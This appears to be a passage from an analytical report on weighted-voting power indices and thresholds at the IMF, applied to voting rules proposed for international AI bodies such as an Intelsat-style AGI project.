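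The six measures agree closely, but they are not independent evidence. The United States accounts for about 57% of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of the votes. Squaring the gaps also makes the Euclidean distance depend heavily on the largest member. These measures therefore largely indicate the threshold at which the United States' share of power matches its share of votes.

The result for the maximal ratio is weaker. At 60%, the largest factor is 1.149, for Djibouti, which ranks 165th by votes. Djibouti probably stands out from countries with almost the same number of votes because of rounding. It has 0.0351% of the votes and is the smallest member whose share rounds up to 0.04%, which is 1.14 times the true figure. If the calculation used rounded shares, this measure is weak evidence of which threshold fits best.

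Leech's figures support a best fit between power and votes at a threshold between 55% and 60%. In Leech's table of indices, the figures at 55% for the United States (17.55%), Japan, Germany and France equal their shares of the votes, so that column seems to contain votes by mistake. The absolute measures don't have this problem. In 1999 the United States had 2.8 times as many votes as Japan. By the absolute measures, it had 3.7 times as much power as Japan at a threshold of 55% and 2.4 times as much at 60%, so the two ratios must have matched somewhere in between.

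Results for the Executive Board are similar. In *Correlation and Inequality in Weighted Majority Voting Games*, Bhattacherjee and Sarkar (2019) studied the 24 Directors then on the Board at thresholds from 1% to 99%. The correlation between votes and power was highest at 60%, and the best threshold by the Gini index was 61%. At 60%, the American Director had 16.6% of the power and 16.5% of the votes. Bhattacherjee and Sarkar suggest that the IMF consider this threshold in any future change to its rules.

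They also applied the method to the Council of the European Union before Brexit, with each country's population as its votes. The best threshold was 66%, almost the same as the 65% the EU uses. They left out the EU's second requirement, the support of 55% of member states, so they tested a simplified rule. The result suggests that the best threshold varies with how a body distributes its votes.

#### Changing the votes instead

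Another way to match power to votes is to keep the threshold and change the votes. Leech's procedure for this starts with a guess at each member's votes and calculates the resulting power. It then adds votes where a member has too little power, removes them where a member has too much, and repeats these steps until the gaps are almost gone.

To have 17.55% of the power in 1999, the United States would have needed 14.06% of the votes at a threshold of 50% and 69.78% at a threshold of 85%. With 69.78%, it could have passed every ordinary decision alone. The United States already had a veto at 85% with about a quarter of that share, so the figure is a poor guide to how many votes it needed. The index was too low at that threshold to reflect the veto.

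Bhattacherjee and Sarkar object to this approach for a different reason. The IMF's votes reflect each country's financial contribution, and they would lose that meaning if an algorithm set them. Changing the threshold leaves the votes as they are and is easier to explain to the public.

#### What a good fit leaves out

Bhattacherjee and Sarkar prove that the Banzhaf measures and Coleman's measures of members' power always give the same correlation between power and votes, and the same inequality in power. Each measure multiplies a member's number of swings by a factor that is the same for every member, and this scaling changes neither correlation nor inequality. Bhattacherjee and Sarkar suggest that there is perhaps no essential difference between these measures, and that counting swings is enough.

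This is true when comparing members under one threshold. But the scaling changes with the threshold, and those changes distinguish power to act from power to block. By Petróczy's figures, 26.16% of all possible groups can pass a proposal at a threshold of 58% and 20.48% at 60%, compared with about half under a simple majority. None of the six measures of fit reflects this.

They do not take blocking into account either. In Leech's figures for a 60% threshold, the United States' share of power was slightly below its share of votes, yet 98% of winning groups would have lost without it. In Bhattacherjee and Sarkar's study, the figure for the Executive Board at the same threshold was 89.5%. A threshold can therefore make a country's share of power match its share of votes almost exactly while leaving it able to block nearly everything, at least if the other members vote at random.

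### Why four countries score the same at 85%

At a threshold of 85%, the United States, Japan, China and Germany all have an index of 2.91%, although only the United States has a veto. The table gives Petróczy's figures for the ten largest members, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Country | Votes | Index at 50% | Index at 85% | Power to prevent action at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
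| United States | 16.49% | 23.26% | 2.91% | 1 |
| Japan | 6.14% | 5.54% | 2.91% | about 1.00 |
| China | 6.08% | 5.49% | 2.91% | about 1.00 |
| Germany | 5.31% | 4.84% | 2.91% | about 1.00 |
| France | 4.03% | 3.70% | 2.89% | 0.99 |
| United Kingdom | 4.03% | 3.70% | 2.89% | 0.99 |
| Italy | 3.02% | 2.78% | 2.82% | 0.97 |
| India | 2.63% | 2.43% | 2.73% | 0.94 |
| Russia | 2.59% | 2.39% | 2.72% | 0.93 |
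| Brazil | 2.22% | 2.05% | 2.59% | 0.89 |

The last column shows each member's power to prevent action, which is the share of winning groups that would lose without that member. At 85%, no group can win without the United States, so its swings equal the number of winning groups. Dividing another member's index by the American index therefore gives this share for that member. For Brazil, it is 2.59 ÷ 2.91, or 0.89.

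Brazil has 2.22% of the votes but is essential to 89% of winning groups, because groups that reach the 85% threshold usually have very few votes to spare. If every member votes by tossing a coin, the supporters of a proposal have 50% of the votes on average, and usually between about 39% and 61%. Kurz's count for early 2016 implies that only about one group in 87,000 reached 85%. By Leech's figures for 1999, only about one in 184 of the groups that reached 85% also reached 90%. Almost any large member could bring the others below 85% by leaving.

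The IMF quota increase of December 2023 passed with 92.9% of the votes, according to Kipruto (2023), *IMF greenlights 50% quota boost for global financial stability*. If Japan had withdrawn its support, about 86.8% would have remained, still enough to pass. The increase would also have passed without any other single member except the United States, whose withdrawal would have left about 76.4%, so only the United States had a swing. This is just one vote, but a body that looks for consensus will probably produce larger majorities than if its members voted by coin toss.

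So power to prevent action is a limited test for a veto. It separates a veto from ordinary blocking power quite clearly among five members, but much less clearly among 191. Leech's table rounds the American figure up to 1 at thresholds of 75% and 80%, even though the other members had enough votes to pass a proposal without the United States. The safest check is whether the other members can reach the threshold on their own.

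The Shapley-Shubik index separates the countries better than the Banzhaf index does. Using the 2015 votes and an 85% threshold, Kurz found a Shapley-Shubik index of 18.93% for the United States and 6.51% for Japan, while their Banzhaf indices were the same to three decimal places. The Shapley-Shubik index gives much more weight to groups that include most of the members, and these groups can often reach 85% without Japan but never without the United States. Across all members, the gaps between the two indices add up to 54 percentage points at a threshold of 85%, but only 9 points at 50%. The choice of index therefore matters most at the 85% threshold, which the IMF uses for the decisions it treats as most important.

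But it also does not show the veto, as in the five-member example. The American figure is 19.53% at a threshold of 50% and 18.93% at 85%.

### Which countries can block together

The table below shows the smallest groups that can block or pass a proposal if every member takes part, calculated from the votes that Petróczy lists.

| Threshold | Fewest countries that can block, with the US | Fewest countries that can block, without the US | Fewest countries that can pass a proposal |
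|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| 58% | 6 | 12 | 13 |
| 60% | 6 | 11 | 14 |
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 22 |
| 85% | 1 | 3 | 47 |

*Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) also gives nine as the smallest number of countries that can approve a decision at the Board of Governors. When the threshold is 85%, the 46 largest members fall just short of it. The other 145 members, three-quarters of the membership, have 15.05% of the votes between them, so they could block a decision if they all agreed. In practice, three large countries could block one far more easily.

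Governments are more likely to act with their usual partners than in the smallest possible group. These are the totals for some familiar groups:

| Group | Votes | Thresholds at which it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa (the five original BRICS members) | 14.15% | None of the five |
| The same five with Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates | 16.84% | 85% |
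| The EU's 27 members | 25.52% | 85% |
| The G7 (United States, Japan, Germany, France, United Kingdom, Italy and Canada) | 41.24% | 60%, 70% and 85% |
| The United States and the EU's 27 members | 42.01% | 58%, 60%, 70% and 85% |

The EU total is a sum of votes rather than percentages because Petróczy's table lists Poland's share as 0.43%, although its 42,406 votes are 0.84% of all votes.

The G7 can block a decision at a threshold of 60% but not at 58%. Each threshold is the best fit by some measure, and the measures differ so little that a negotiator could defend either. This seemingly technical choice would therefore decide whether seven rich countries can together block a proposal.

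The G7 could block a decision at 60% but not at 58%, though the difference is small. At 60%, it has only 1.24 points more than it needs, and its smallest member, Canada, has 2.22% of the votes, so it could block only if all seven members voted together. At 58%, it is 0.76 points short, and a single partner the size of Norway would be enough to close the gap. The United States and the EU together could block at 58% without any other partner, but by only 683 votes out of about five million.

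BRICS gained the ability to block some IMF decisions by admitting new members, without any change in the IMF's rules or votes. Its five original members are 0.85 percentage points short of blocking a decision that needs 85% of the votes. Indonesia's 0.95% closes that gap, and so do the combined votes of Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. The group could therefore still block if any one of these five newcomers left. Saudi Arabia, whose membership has been unclear, would add 2.01%.

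The EU has a much larger margin at 85%. Its members could block a decision even without Germany and France, because the other 25 have 16.18% of the votes. At 70%, all 27 members together would need partners with about another 4.5% of the votes to block a decision.

These totals show what each group could do if its members agreed, but some members often disagree. China and India, for example, both belong to BRICS but are rivals. A reader who doubts that a group would vote together can take a country out and add up the votes again.

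### When the votes change

The latest increase in IMF quotas still needed members' consent in August 2026, when the IMF moved the deadline to 15 November, as Yaregal (2026) reports in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*. Petróczy writes that the increase took effect at the end of 2024, but this mistake does not affect the results, because the votes in Petróczy's table match the old quotas.

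The increase would raise every quota by the same proportion, so members' quota shares would not change. Basic votes grow in step with the total, so every member would have about 1.5 times as many votes as before, and the same countries could block the same decisions.

This is only true once every member has paid, because a country's votes rise when it pays for its increase. Kurz's figures are from February 2016, shortly after an earlier increase took effect, when the United States and Japan already had their new votes but China and Germany did not. The American voting weight rose from 16.74% to 23.26%, and its Banzhaf index at a threshold of 50% rose from 24.3% to 45.4%. Japan's voting weight rose from 6.23% to 8.66%, but its index at 50% fell from 5.5% to 4.1%. China's voting weight fell from 3.81% to 2.70%, although the reform would eventually triple its votes.

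With the present increase, a delay could also deprive the United States of its veto at 85%, because its voting weight would fall to about 11.7% if every other member received its new votes first. This is unlikely under the IMF's rules. No increase can take effect until members with 85% of all IMF quotas have consented (IMF, 2025), and the United States holds about 17.4% of them, so the other members cannot start the process without it.

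## Why one threshold fits the IMF's votes, and why a small body may have none

Petróczy found the IMF's best threshold by calculating the power of 191 members at 38 different thresholds. A short formula gives almost the same answer from one number, the sum of the members' squared voting weights. Słomczyński and Życzkowski derived the formula for the Council of the European Union in *From a toy model to the double square root voting system* (2007), crediting Feix and colleagues with the central idea. The derivation shows why power follows votes at only one threshold and which bodies the formula does not suit.

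### Where power is proportional to votes

Suppose that every member votes by tossing a coin, as the Banzhaf index assumes. A member with weight w then adds either w or nothing to the yes vote. That is w/2 on average, with a variance of w²/4. Adding up all the members gives the total yes vote:

mean = 1/2

standard deviation = 1/2 × √(sum of squared weights)

In a body with many members, the possible totals form a roughly bell-shaped curve around 50%. At the IMF, the squared weights sum to 0.0476, so the standard deviation is about 10.9 percentage points.

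A member has a swing when the other supporters hold at least q − w of the votes but less than q. The chance of this is the area under the other members' curve over that range, a strip of width w. The curve's mean is 1/2 − w/2 and the strip's midpoint is q − w/2, so every member's strip is centred q − 1/2 above the mean. A member with twice the votes has a strip twice as wide, centred at the same distance from the mean. If the curve has the same average height over both strips, that member has exactly twice the power.

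The heights usually differ, partly because the curve bends. Near the peak it bends downward, so a wide strip has a lower average height than a narrow one. Far from the peak it bends upward, so the wide strip has the higher average. The curve also depends on which member is left out. Leaving out a large member reduces the variation in the others' total, which makes the curve narrower, with a taller peak and thinner tails. This effect is about three times as strong as the bending and works in the opposite direction. Large members therefore have more power per vote than small ones at a threshold near 50%, and less at a high threshold, as is the case for the United States at the IMF.

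Both effects disappear one standard deviation above the mean, where the curve changes from bending down to bending up. It is almost a straight line there, and making it slightly narrower barely changes its height. This gives the formula:

best threshold ≈ 1/2 × (1 + √(sum of squared weights))

Expanding Słomczyński and Życzkowski's expression for a member's power shows how the two effects combine. Let v be the member's weight divided by √(sum of squared weights), and let the threshold be t standard deviations above 50%. For small v:

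absolute Banzhaf measure ≈ constant × v × (1 + (1 − t²) × v²/3)

The constant is the same for every member, so power is proportional to votes when t is 1 and the last bracket equals 1.

Although this threshold fits better, it reduces each member's absolute Banzhaf measure to only about 61% of what it would be under a simple majority. About 16% of all possible groups of members can pass a proposal, however many members the body has.

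The 2007 paper is the better source for the formula. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues, 2019) prints it with the inverse of the sum instead of the square root of the sum, which would put the IMF's best threshold at about 1,100%.

### How well the formula works

Słomczyński and Życzkowski tested the formula on the EU, giving each country votes in proportion to the square root of its population. The square root comes from Penrose, who showed that if people vote at random, a citizen's chance of deciding a national vote is inversely proportional to the square root of the population. All citizens would therefore have equal influence if each country's power were proportional to the square root of its population. The table compares the formula's thresholds with the best-fitting ones found by direct calculation.

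| Body | Members | Formula | Best fit by calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU in 1995, square-root votes | 15 | 64.9% | 64.4% |
| EU in 2004, square-root votes | 25 | 62.2% | 62.0% |
| EU in 2007, square-root votes | 27 | 61.6% | 61.5% |
| IMF Board of Governors | 191 | 60.9% | 58% to 60% |
| Five members with 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 votes | 5 | 75.8% | 66% to 67% |

The EU results do not depend on Europe's particular populations. In *Penrose voting system and optimal quota* (2006), the same two researchers generated a hundred random sets of populations for each size of body. Every set had a threshold at which power and votes roughly matched. This threshold averaged 66.0% for bodies of 10 members and 61.4% for bodies of 26.

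The formula works better for the IMF than its own conditions would suggest. It requires the largest weight to be much smaller than √(sum of squared weights), which is 21.8% at the IMF, but the American weight is 16.49%, about three-quarters of that. The remaining error of one to three points still matters, because the American index falls steeply in this range. Petróczy's inequality figures imply that the United States would have about 14% of the power at a threshold of 61%, compared with 16.94% at 58%.

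Słomczyński and Życzkowski also offer a simpler rule, 1/2 × (1 + 1/√M), which needs only the number of members, M. It suits square-root votes, which are fairly equal, but for the IMF it gives a threshold of 53.6%, at which the United States would have about 21% of the power. The IMF's votes are so concentrated that, for this purpose, its 191 members are equivalent to about 21 members with equal votes (1 ÷ 0.0476). Using 21 for M brings the threshold back to 61%.

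Whether a member is too dominant for the formula depends on both its own share and how finely the other votes are divided. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) gives an example in which a member with 5% of the votes has nearly all the power. This can happen under a simple majority if tens of thousands of tiny members hold the other 95%. If they vote at random, their votes almost cancel out, so the large member nearly always decides the result.

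### Why small bodies are different

For the five-member body, the formula gives a threshold of about 76 votes. The table shows the Banzhaf index at thresholds below and above that. The last column adds up the gaps between each member's share of power and its share of votes.

| Threshold | A (40 votes) | B (25) | C (15) | D (12) | E (8) | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56–60 | 44.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 16.0 |
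| 61–63 | 52.4% | 23.8% | 14.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 24.8 |
| 64–65 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 30.0 |
| 66–67 | 42.9% | 23.8% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 4.8% | 10.3 |
| 68–73 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 14.0 |
| 74–75 | 36.8% | 26.3% | 15.8% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 11.8 |
| 76–77 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0% | 26.0 |
| 78–80 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 20.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 26.7 |

At a threshold of 76, B has as much power as A, and E has none. The fit is much worse than at 67, though a threshold of 75 would fit almost as well as 67. A, C, D and E have exactly 75 votes together, so at 76 they can no longer pass a proposal without B. B therefore gains a veto, and E loses its only swing.

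By the formula's test, A is only slightly more dominant than the United States is at the IMF. A's weight is 78% of √(sum of squared weights), compared with 76% for the United States. The bigger difference is in the number of other members. The 190 other countries can produce so many different totals that their curve is almost smooth, whereas B, C, D and E can produce only 16. Power therefore jumps when the threshold passes one of these 16 totals and stays the same between them. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) accordingly limits the formula to bodies with a relatively large number of members.

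Small bodies also have few possible distributions of power, whatever votes and threshold they choose. Two rules are equivalent if the same groups have enough votes to win under both. Counting equivalent rules once, and ignoring which member is which, Boratyn and colleagues report only 5 weighted rules for three members, 14 for four, 62 for five, 566 for six and 11,971 for seven. The number of possible distributions of power can be lower than these counts but not higher, since different rules can produce the same distribution.

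With three members, for example, the Banzhaf index can only be 100/0/0, 60/20/20, 50/50/0 or equal thirds, so three countries cannot have a 50/30/20 split. Five members cannot exactly match a split of 40/25/15/12/8 either. A share of 15% requires the total number of swings to be a multiple of 20, and a share of 12% requires a multiple of 25, so the total would have to be at least 100, but five members never have more than 30 swings between them.

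Varying only the threshold, from 51 to 100 votes, produces 14 of the 62 possible rules for this body. A threshold of 66 or 67 fits best, and that fit may be good enough in practice, but it gives A a veto. If no member is to have a veto, the smallest total gap is 16 points, at a threshold of 56 to 60.

### How far a threshold can change one member's power

Zuckerman, Faliszewski and colleagues (2008), in *Manipulating the Quota in Weighted Voting Games*, studied what someone could do to a member's power by choosing the threshold. For every member except the largest, they found votes for which one threshold gives the member some power and another gives it none. They then proved how large the change can be. For the i-th smallest of n members, the absolute Banzhaf measure can change by at most the following amount, where k is n − i:

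(number of ways to choose half of k members, rounding down) ÷ 2^k

For the largest member, the limit is 1 − 1/2^(n − 1). The table shows these limits for a body of five beside the actual changes in the example at thresholds above half.

| Member | Largest change possible in any five-member body | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| D | 0.38 | 0.19 |
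| E | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The limit for the smallest member falls to about 0.06 in a body of 191 members, while the limit for the second-largest stays at 0.50. These are worst cases over all possible votes, so we can infer little from them about any particular body. But they suggest that small members have much more to lose from the choice of threshold when there are few members.

Ranking the members by votes shows whether any threshold could make a particular member powerless. A member is at risk if some member above it has more votes than all the members ranked below that larger member combined. In the example, only E is at risk, because D has 12 votes and only E, with 8, ranks below D. At a threshold of 89, A, B, C and D each have a veto, and their 92 votes are enough to pass a decision, so they never need E. In Petróczy's list of votes, the only IMF member at risk is Tuvalu, the smallest.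 It would be powerless only at a threshold that required every other member's support but not its own. Such thresholds span a range of three votes out of about five million.

In some bodies, no threshold even ranks the members' power in the same order as their votes. Zuckerman and colleagues prove this for votes such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, where each member has more votes than all the smaller ones combined. At every threshold, at least two of the three smallest members have equal power.

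*The Shapley Value as a Function of the Quota* (2011) shows that a member seeking the highest possible Shapley-Shubik index would choose the lowest threshold above half that gives it a veto. For A, this means a threshold of 61 to 63 votes, where its Shapley-Shubik index is 61.7%. A's Banzhaf index also peaks there, at 52.4%.

Comparing two given thresholds is harder in theory. Zuckerman and colleagues prove that finding which one gives a member more power is PP-complete, even if the thresholds differ by only one vote. Computer scientists believe PP-complete problems are harder than the better-known NP-complete ones. This difficulty is unlikely to stop a negotiator, because the calculation is manageable when members' vote counts are not enormous.

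### Choosing votes to produce a given power

The inverse power problem starts with the power each member should have and asks which votes and threshold would produce it. Słomczyński and Życzkowski make each member's votes equal to its desired power and then look for the right threshold. Leech keeps the threshold and adjusts the votes, repeating one step:

new weight = old weight + λ × (desired power − current power)

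Here λ is a positive number that controls the size of each step. Leech stopped when the sum of the squared gaps between desired and current power fell below 10^−15.

Such precision is possible only because the IMF's boards have so many possible distributions of power. In a five-member body, the procedure could get no closer than the best of the 62 rules. Different sets of votes can also produce the same distribution of power, so there may be more than one solution. At a threshold just above 70%, votes of 55, 23 and 22 give the same indices as votes of 50, 25 and 25. If votes also determine what each country pays, members would pay different amounts under these two solutions but have the same power.

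A veto also restricts the choice. Fischer and Schotter (1978) prove in *The inevitability of the "paradox of redistribution" in the allocation of voting weights* that a member with a veto has at least as much power as any other member. In a body of n members, its Banzhaf index is therefore at least 1/n. In a five-member body, no set of votes could give a member both a veto and less than 20% of the power.

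### Losing votes and gaining power

The paradox in the title of Fischer and Schotter's paper is that a member can lose votes and gain power. In their simplest example, three members have 55, 35 and 10 votes, and a proposal needs more than 70 votes to pass. The first two must agree, and the third is powerless, so the indices are 50%, 50% and 0%. If the votes change to 50, 25 and 25, the first member can pass a proposal with either of the others, so its index rises to 60% although it has lost five votes.

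The change can be very small. Suppose that, in the five-member body with a threshold of 67, B and D each lose one vote and E gains two. A, C and D now total 66 votes, one too few to pass a proposal, so B gains a swing when it joins them. B's swings rise from 5 to 6 and its index from 23.8% to 30%, so it gains power in both absolute and relative terms.

Fischer and Schotter prove that some redistribution has this effect in every body of six or more members by the Banzhaf index, and of seven or more by the Shapley-Shubik index. Under a simple majority, four members are enough. The proof puts a tiny member in a crucial position. With a 70% threshold, for example, a member with 1% of the votes has 20% of the power if two others have 69.25% and 29.25% and five more have 0.1% each. The largest member is just short of the threshold, and the member with 1% can make up the difference.

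This proves that the paradox is always possible, but not that it is common. To estimate its frequency, Fischer and Schotter compared random pairs of vote distributions. They found the paradox in up to 30% of pairs, with the highest rate for six members. It was least common at thresholds around 70%, and they had no simple explanation for this. Real reforms usually change votes much less than a switch between two random distributions would, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the paradox would happen in practice.

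Fischer and Schotter cite a redistribution of IMF votes in the 1970s that reduced the voting weights of 38 countries but raised their Banzhaf indices. That comparison used a threshold of 80% before the change and 85% after it. Raising the threshold spreads the index more equally, which by itself would increase the shares of small members. Fischer and Schotter are right that this paradox can occur without a change in the threshold, but these 38 cases do not show how much of the increase came from redistributing the votes.

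By Kurz's figures for early 2016, Japan's voting weight had risen, but its Banzhaf index at an unchanged 50% threshold had fallen because the American weight had risen even more. Similarly, if votes in an AI body followed investment, a country could invest more, gain votes and still lose power.

The best threshold also changes when votes or membership change. Słomczyński and Życzkowski therefore advise against writing a fixed threshold into a constitution, so that a body can adjust it as members join. Adjusting it would keep each member's power closer to its share of the votes. But each adjustment could give some members a veto or take one away, so members would have good reason to fight over what looks like a technical correction.

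## Voting rules proposed for international AI bodies, and who could block under them

Official plans for an international AI body were at an early stage in late 2026. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to set up independent oversight. He spoke at the close of a summit in Barbados, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Neither report covers how countries would vote on any of this.

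The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated, is further along. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, reports that 29 countries signed its founding treaty in July 2026. By November it had 38 founding members, and China was the first to ratify the treaty, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

Sun and Zhou (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, list decision-making procedures among the treaty's contents but don't describe them. They add that members will act on the principle of sovereign equality. That may point to one vote per country, but the UN Charter also rests on sovereign equality and gives five countries a veto in the Security Council. If the 38 founders had one vote each and a proposal needed two-thirds of them, any 13 could block it, and China would have no more voting power than any other member.

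The organisation's voting rule may not matter much for AI safety, because a vote there would probably not stop anyone from building a dangerous system. Sun and Zhou describe the organisation as a platform for exchange and cooperation that will not place unnecessary restrictions on a country's AI development.

### Bodies that oversee and bodies that build

An international AI body could oversee what its members do, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear energy, or it could pool their money to build AI. In a joint project, the obvious way to weight votes is by how much each member contributes, since that can be measured. Oversight bodies lack an equally obvious measure, and the IAEA gives each member one vote.

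*An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, compares the rules of both. It is a rough survey that takes much of its information from conversations with language models, so anyone drafting a treaty should check its details against the original agreements.

Even when every member has one vote, the voting threshold determines which groups can block a decision. The IAEA's Board has 35 members and reserves 13 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology. It needs a two-thirds majority to approve a budget or elect a Director General, which is 24 votes if all members vote. Any 12 members can therefore block these decisions, so the 13 advanced countries could do so together. They could not block a decision that needs only a simple majority, because the other 22 members have more than the 18 votes required.

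The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, divides the 36 members of its Council into four chambers. Three chambers have four members each, drawn from the largest consumers of the minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining and the main exporters. The fourth has 24 developing countries. A substantive decision needs the support of two-thirds of the whole Council and no majority against it in any chamber. Three of the four investors can therefore block a proposal that the other 33 members support. An AI body could give the main chip-making countries a chamber of their own, which would let them block decisions without any extra votes.

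Joint projects also differ in how they allocate votes. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives its members one vote each, although outside observers pushed for weighted voting. ITER, which is building an experimental fusion reactor, ties votes to contributions. The EU has 45.6% of the votes, while China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States have 9.1% each. Many of ITER's most important decisions, including its budget and the admission of new members, need unanimity, so any of the seven members can block them.

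If ITER used a simple majority, the EU would have a Banzhaf index of 83.8% but no veto, because it has less than half the votes and the other six members together could outvote it. With a two-thirds threshold, its index would fall to 41.2%, but it would have a veto.

### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought observes that most proposals for a joint AI project stay at a high level. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is an exception. It outlines an organisation that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The model is Intelsat, the international organisation that set up and ran a global satellite communications system from 1964. Forethought expects many of the specifics to be wrong but includes them so that others can examine and criticise the design.

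The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would invest in the project and receive equity, or shares in its ownership, and votes would follow equity:

| Holder | Share of equity | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
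| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% | Only the part that countries buy |

A country is in good standing if it does not train frontier AI models without the project's permission and has not attacked project members. These countries would share half of the 10% equally and the other half in proportion to population.

It is unclear whether those shares carry votes. Forethought ties votes to equity, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and a country can be in good standing without joining. The board of governors would include only countries with more than 1% of the investment. India has about 18% of the world's population and would receive about 0.9% of the equity if every country qualified, so even India would not reach 1% through those shares alone.

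Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of the votes. The United States can pass or block any of them alone, so no other member's vote can affect the outcome. Selling more equity would not change this, because the American share never falls below 52%.

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founders. They include choosing the company that develops AGI, limiting the values or loyalties it can give the AI, deploying a model, and releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Excluding an applicant, deciding which countries are in good standing, enforcing the rules, and amending the treaty also count as major.

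Some decisions that matter for safety are not on the list of major decisions. Members would need the project's approval to train a model outside it using more than 10^27 operations, and the project could change this limit over time. If these are ordinary decisions, the United States alone could approve a large training run or raise the limit for everyone. The list may be meant only as a set of examples, but a higher threshold protects the other members only when a decision counts as major.

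#### Two-thirds of which votes?

The draft treaty in the proposal's appendix omits the founder condition and requires only two-thirds of the vote share for a major decision. The omission may be a mistake, since the main proposal relies on the condition to constrain the United States, but it would change who can block major decisions.

The 23% would go on sale in stages, so part of the equity would have no owner for some time. If only issued equity that carries votes counts towards the total, the American share starts far above 52%. The table assumes that the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. One point is 1% of all the equity.

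| Who holds votes | Points that count | US share of votes | Points the US needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | None |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| The same, after countries buy 1 more point | 78 | 66.7% | None |
| The same, after countries buy 10 more points | 87 | 59.8% | 6 |
| The same, after countries buy all 23 points | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |

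The United States can therefore reach two-thirds alone until other countries buy more than one point. If the 10% carries no votes, other countries would have to buy more than 11 points to prevent this. If companies bought all 23 points, the United States would never need another country's votes, because equity held by companies carries no votes.

Under the draft treaty, the United States could also keep its two-thirds of the votes. Excluding an applicant is a major decision, so while the United States held that share, it could turn away any country whose purchase would reduce its share below two-thirds. It could also amend the treaty alone. The timing of the sales isn't listed as a major decision, so the United States could presumably control that too.

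If unsold equity also counted, a major decision would need two-thirds of 100 points, or 66.7, and the nine founders have only 67 between them. While only the founders held votes, any founder with more than a third of a point would therefore have a veto. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, each would hold almost 1.9 points, so a major decision would need all nine founders. The draft does not say whether unsold equity counts, so the same threshold could let the United States decide alone or require unanimity. The IMF's rules avoid this problem by specifying whether each threshold applies to the votes cast or to the total.

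Once countries have bought everything, blocking a major decision would take more than 33.3% of the votes. Non-founders would have 33%, so they could not block anything that all nine founders supported. A group without the United States would need more than 33.3 of the 48 percentage points held by other countries, or about 70% of them.

### What the founder condition adds

Two-thirds of nine founders is six, so any four can block a major decision. While only the founders hold votes, this condition is the only constraint on the United States, which has enough votes by itself. The United States needs five of the other eight founders to agree, and those eight cannot pass anything without it.

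The United States has a swing in all 93 groups that include it and at least five of the eight other founders. Each other founder has a swing in the 35 groups that include it, the United States and exactly four of the remaining seven. The Banzhaf index is therefore 24.9% for the United States and 9.4% for each other founder. Without the founder condition, the figures would be 100% and 0%.

The United States keeps its veto, so its power to prevent action is 1. For each of the other eight countries it is 35/93, or 0.38. These figures don't depend on how the eight divide their 15%, so New Zealand would have as much voting power as Japan. This is because the founder condition counts countries, and the American votes alone meet the other requirement.

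Apart from the United States, the founders fall into two groups. The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes alliance, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Each group has four members, so either could block a major decision by itself. To pass one, the United States would need the support of at least one country from each group.

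Forethought gives the four chip countries only as examples, and adding or removing a founder would change how many it takes to pass or block a decision. With eight founders, a two-thirds majority would still require six, so three could block. With ten, it would require seven, and it would take four to block.

Blocking by founders is much easier than blocking by votes. If the eight had equal shares, four of them, together holding 7.5% of the equity, could stop a decision, while non-founders holding 33% could not. China, which Forethought would encourage to join as a non-founder, could buy all 23 points and still be unable to block anything alone. The proposal also has safeguards outside the vote, such as kill switches in data centres and model weights split among the founders.

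### Why no threshold removes a majority holder's veto

Would a different threshold have constrained the United States without the founder condition? A higher threshold can force a member with more than half the votes to find partners, but it cannot take away the member's veto. Suppose that the member has a share w of the votes, where w is more than 50%, and that the threshold q is at least 50%. The other members together have:

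100% − w < 50% ≤ q

The other members therefore cannot reach the threshold without the largest member. If w is at least q, the largest member can also pass proposals alone.

Lowering the threshold below half would create a different problem, because two opposing proposals could both pass. If the largest member had 52% of the votes and the threshold were 45%, the other members could pass a proposal together, and the largest member could pass the opposite proposal alone.

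The table shows the effect of the threshold in a simplified body where one member has 52 votes and eight have 6 each. The number of swings is in brackets.

| Threshold | Large member's index | Each small member's index | Each small member's power to prevent action | Small members needed to block without the large one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 100% (256) | 0% (0) | 0 | They cannot block |
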